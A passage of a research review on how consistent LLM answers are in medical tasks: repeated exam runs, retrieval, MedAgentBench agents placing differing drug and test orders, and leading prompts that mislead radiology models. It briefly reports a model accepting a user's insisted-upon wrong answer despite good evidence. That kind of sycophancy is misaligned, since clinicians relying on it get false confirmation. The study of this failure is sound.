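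A model can get nearly the same score on repeated runs while changing many of its answers. *Performance of large language models* describes five attempts by GPT-3.5 at a 335-question practice exam in radiation and cancer biology. The model changed 21% to 33% of its answers from one attempt to the next, but its score stayed between 60% and 62% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Two studies repeated medical questions with and without retrieval. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. Each model answered 1,273 American licensing-exam questions three times at a temperature of 0.1. With retrieval, the prompt also included up to three passages from explanations written for a different medical exam.

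| Model | Accuracy, no search (%) | Accuracy, retrieval (%) | Agreement between repeats, no search (%) | Agreement between repeats, retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

Retrieval had no significant effect on accuracy, and the answers were already so consistent that it could hardly have made them more consistent. However, it changed which questions the models got right. Gemma gained 156 correct answers and lost 145, so retrieval changed the outcome on 24% of the questions, while asking again changed almost nothing. This suggests that when a model at a very low temperature changes its answer after retrieval, the cause is usually the new prompt rather than chance. The same may be true of many answers that RaR corrected or made wrong.

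Buskila's figures probably overstate how consistent other systems are. The models in that study had to return only a letter in a fixed format, so two runs had little text in which to differ, whereas the models in the radiology studies wrote much longer answers.

*Graph retrieval augmented large language models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit with eight older models. The questions described 200 patients with rare genetic diseases that affect the face. Each question had a multiple-choice and an open version, and each model answered every question five times. The evidence came from a database of diseases, genes and facial features built from 509 publications. In one version of the system, the model wrote the database query, while the other used software to search for entries similar to the patient's description.

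The software version raised average accuracy on the open questions from 54.6% to 87.7% for the 100 cases that the database covered, and from 41.8% to 63.6% for the 100 that it didn't. Consistency, which Song and colleagues defined as the share of the five answers that matched the most common one, rose with both versions. With retrieval, GPT-4o's consistency was between 95.8% and 99.0%.

The version in which the model wrote the query was more fragile. Gemini Pro could rarely write a valid query, and its accuracy on the open questions about covered cases fell from 25.2% without retrieval to 1.2%. With the software version, its accuracy was 86.0%. An agentic system also depends on the model's ability to write queries whenever the model words its own searches.

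Song and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for three OpenAI models. With retrieval, the standard deviation of accuracy across the six settings was 54% smaller on average. Part of this reduction comes from higher accuracy, because accuracy near 95% can vary less than accuracy near 69%. But GPT-4o's scores also became steadier on the open questions about cases outside the database, where accuracy with retrieval was 60% to 72%.

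Consistency was about the same for covered and uncovered cases, although accuracy was much lower for the uncovered ones. Song and colleagues explain that the search returns the same evidence each time, so the answers stay consistent even when that evidence is wrong.

Retrieval could make wrong answers harder to detect by making them more consistent across runs. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions ten times each without search. It gave the same answer all ten times on 90% of the questions it got right and on 25% of those it got wrong. A doctor could therefore ask GPT-4 again and treat a changed answer as a sign of possible error. If a system with search finds the same misleading page on every run, its wrong answers may repeat as reliably as its right ones.

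Both comparisons used a single round of retrieval, so they don't show whether an agent that searches several times is more or less repeatable than the same model without search. To find out, researchers could run a system such as RaR five times from start to finish and also have the models answer five times from one saved report. The difference in variation between the two sets of answers would show how much comes from the searching.

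### When an agent places orders

Repeated runs matter more when a system acts on its answer. In MedAgentBench, an agent reads patients' files in a simulated hospital record system and, where needed, records measurements or orders drugs, tests and referrals. The agent is normally scored on one attempt per task. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran 50 of the tasks five times each with identical inputs. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at temperatures of 0.05 (almost no randomness) and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. They compared the orders as well as the pass or fail verdicts.

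| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Code, dose or recorded value differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed but the verdict stayed the same | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Average share of run pairs with different orders (%) | 8 | 29 | 33 | 78 |

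At temperature 0.7, Llama's orders differed between identical runs on all 43 tasks where it placed any. On 22 of these tasks, the benchmark marked every run as a failure, so its verdicts did not reflect the differences in orders.

Some differences concerned medical content. For one patient with a blood pressure of 118/77, Llama recorded "118/77" under the code for the upper value in one run, 118 under the code for the lower value in another, and 77 under the code for the lower value in a third. In a task about low magnesium, one run ordered a gram of magnesium and another entered a measurement instead.

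Other differences were technical but would matter to a patient. On 12 of the 43 tasks, Llama sent its orders to different addresses on different runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried two such addresses on the real record software, which created the order at one and rejected it at the other. The benchmark returns a success message for any order in a readable format without passing it to that software, so the agent has no chance to notice the mistake.

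These models are not among the strongest. Both have fewer than 10 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in about four bits. They passed between 18% and 31% of runs. When a model passed a task on all five runs, its orders stayed the same, apart from differently worded labels for the same procedure. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, but it doesn't show whether strong agents' successful runs also vary. The models are still relevant to hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company. Milder compression, with eight bits per parameter, didn't solve the problem, because Qwen's orders still differed on all ten tasks where they had differed at a temperature of 0.7.

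Evidence about stronger agents comes from outside medicine. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, GPT-5.4's overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points over three complete reruns. As with GPT-3.5's exam scores, results on individual tasks can change even when the average is steady. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery tasks, versions of GPT and Claude attempted the same 20 tasks three times with different random noise. With solved tasks counted as 1 and unsolved tasks as 0, the variance of the results averaged 0.125, which means that two attempts by the same agent at the same task ended differently at least a quarter of the time.

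*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked at which parts of an agent's behaviour vary. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each did 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. They used simulated tools, such as email and a calendar, that always returned the same result for the same input. Yagubyan scored how similar each pair of runs was on a scale from 0 to 1, once for the sequence of tools and once for the arguments (the details the model fills in, such as a date or search phrase).

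The average score was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments. If two runs call the same search tool and ask for five results, but one searches for "left atrial mass" and the other for "mass in left atrium", their argument score is 0.33, because they share one of three distinct details, the number of results. Part of the gap between the two averages comes from the scoring, because a step where two runs call different tools also scores zero for arguments.

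Runs were correct more often when tool choice was consistent. Where the tool score was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. The argument score did not predict correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. That may be true of the wording of an email, but an argument in a medical system can be a drug dose, and Llama changed doses between identical runs on three MedAgentBench tasks. Search phrases fall between these two cases, because many wordings find the same page but a few miss it.

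Yagubyan also reports that 60% of differences between runs began in the first two steps and suggests monitoring those steps. But the tasks typically took only two or three tool calls, so most differences had to start early. An agent that searches 16 times may behave differently. Vague requests had a clearer effect, lowering the argument score from 0.72 to 0.52.

### Reworded and leading questions

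Two doctors rarely describe a case in the same words, so a system should also tolerate rewording. Wind and colleagues acknowledge that RaR may be sensitive to phrasing, but did not test this. RaR's first step reduces the question to keywords, which might help by removing some differences in style.

Outside medicine, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compares original questions with paraphrases, which were answered using either newly retrieved passages or the original ones. Average accuracy was similar in every case, but the repeated exams show that individual answers can change even when the average barely does. The paper also describes a training method that made answers to paraphrases more consistent and improved accuracy on the original questions.

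Leading questions do more damage. Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested ten models on 400 four-option radiology questions, half of them with images, in a study described in RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*. Each question had a plain version and three biased versions, which added a confident expert-sounding statement, a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was preferable, or a striking but misleading fact.

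| Prompt | Text questions (% correct) | Questions with images (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8 | 59.5 |
| Expert-sounding statement | 63.7 | 14.6 |
| Hint that the sophisticated answer is better | 74.7 | 15.1 |
| Misleading fact | 80.4 | 19.9 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the biased prompts must have steered the models towards particular wrong options on the questions with images. Dietrich and colleagues then told the models to look for misleading cues and ignore them, which restored 5.6 points of accuracy on text questions and 15.8 on questions with images. Showing the models one example of the mistake restored 4.0 and 24.9 points respectively. Neither method brought accuracy back to the level of the plain prompts.

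They didn't test retrieval. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, who worked on both main radiology studies, suggests in a commentary that retrieval could be one of several safeguards. In the closest test, Amirshahi and colleagues worded 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments in three ways. The table shows how often GPT-5's answers agreed with the medical evidence.

| | Wording leans towards the truth | Neutral | Wording leans against the truth |
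|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 95.3 | 86.3 | 77.3 |
| Helpful page | 86.0 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Harmful web page | 76.9 | 80.2 | 74.4 |

With a helpful page, GPT-5 did well even when the wording leaned against the truth. This is weak evidence that retrieval protects against wording effects, because without a page the best and worst wordings differed by about four questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku did equally well without a page whether the wording leaned towards or against the truth, so there was no loss for retrieval to repair. With a harmful page, GPT-5 scored lower under all three wordings. Pagadala and colleagues found that good evidence did not always stop gpt-oss-120b from accepting a wrong answer when the user insisted on it.

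The helpful pages were also chosen in advance. A real system has to find them, and a leading question can distort the search before the model sees any evidence. If a doctor writes that the mass is surely a clot, an agent that words its own queries may search mostly for clots. RaR might resist this better because it researches every answer option, but the answering model would still read the doctor's remark alongside the report. Researchers could test whether RaR helps by giving the same models Dietrich's biased prompts with and without its reports.
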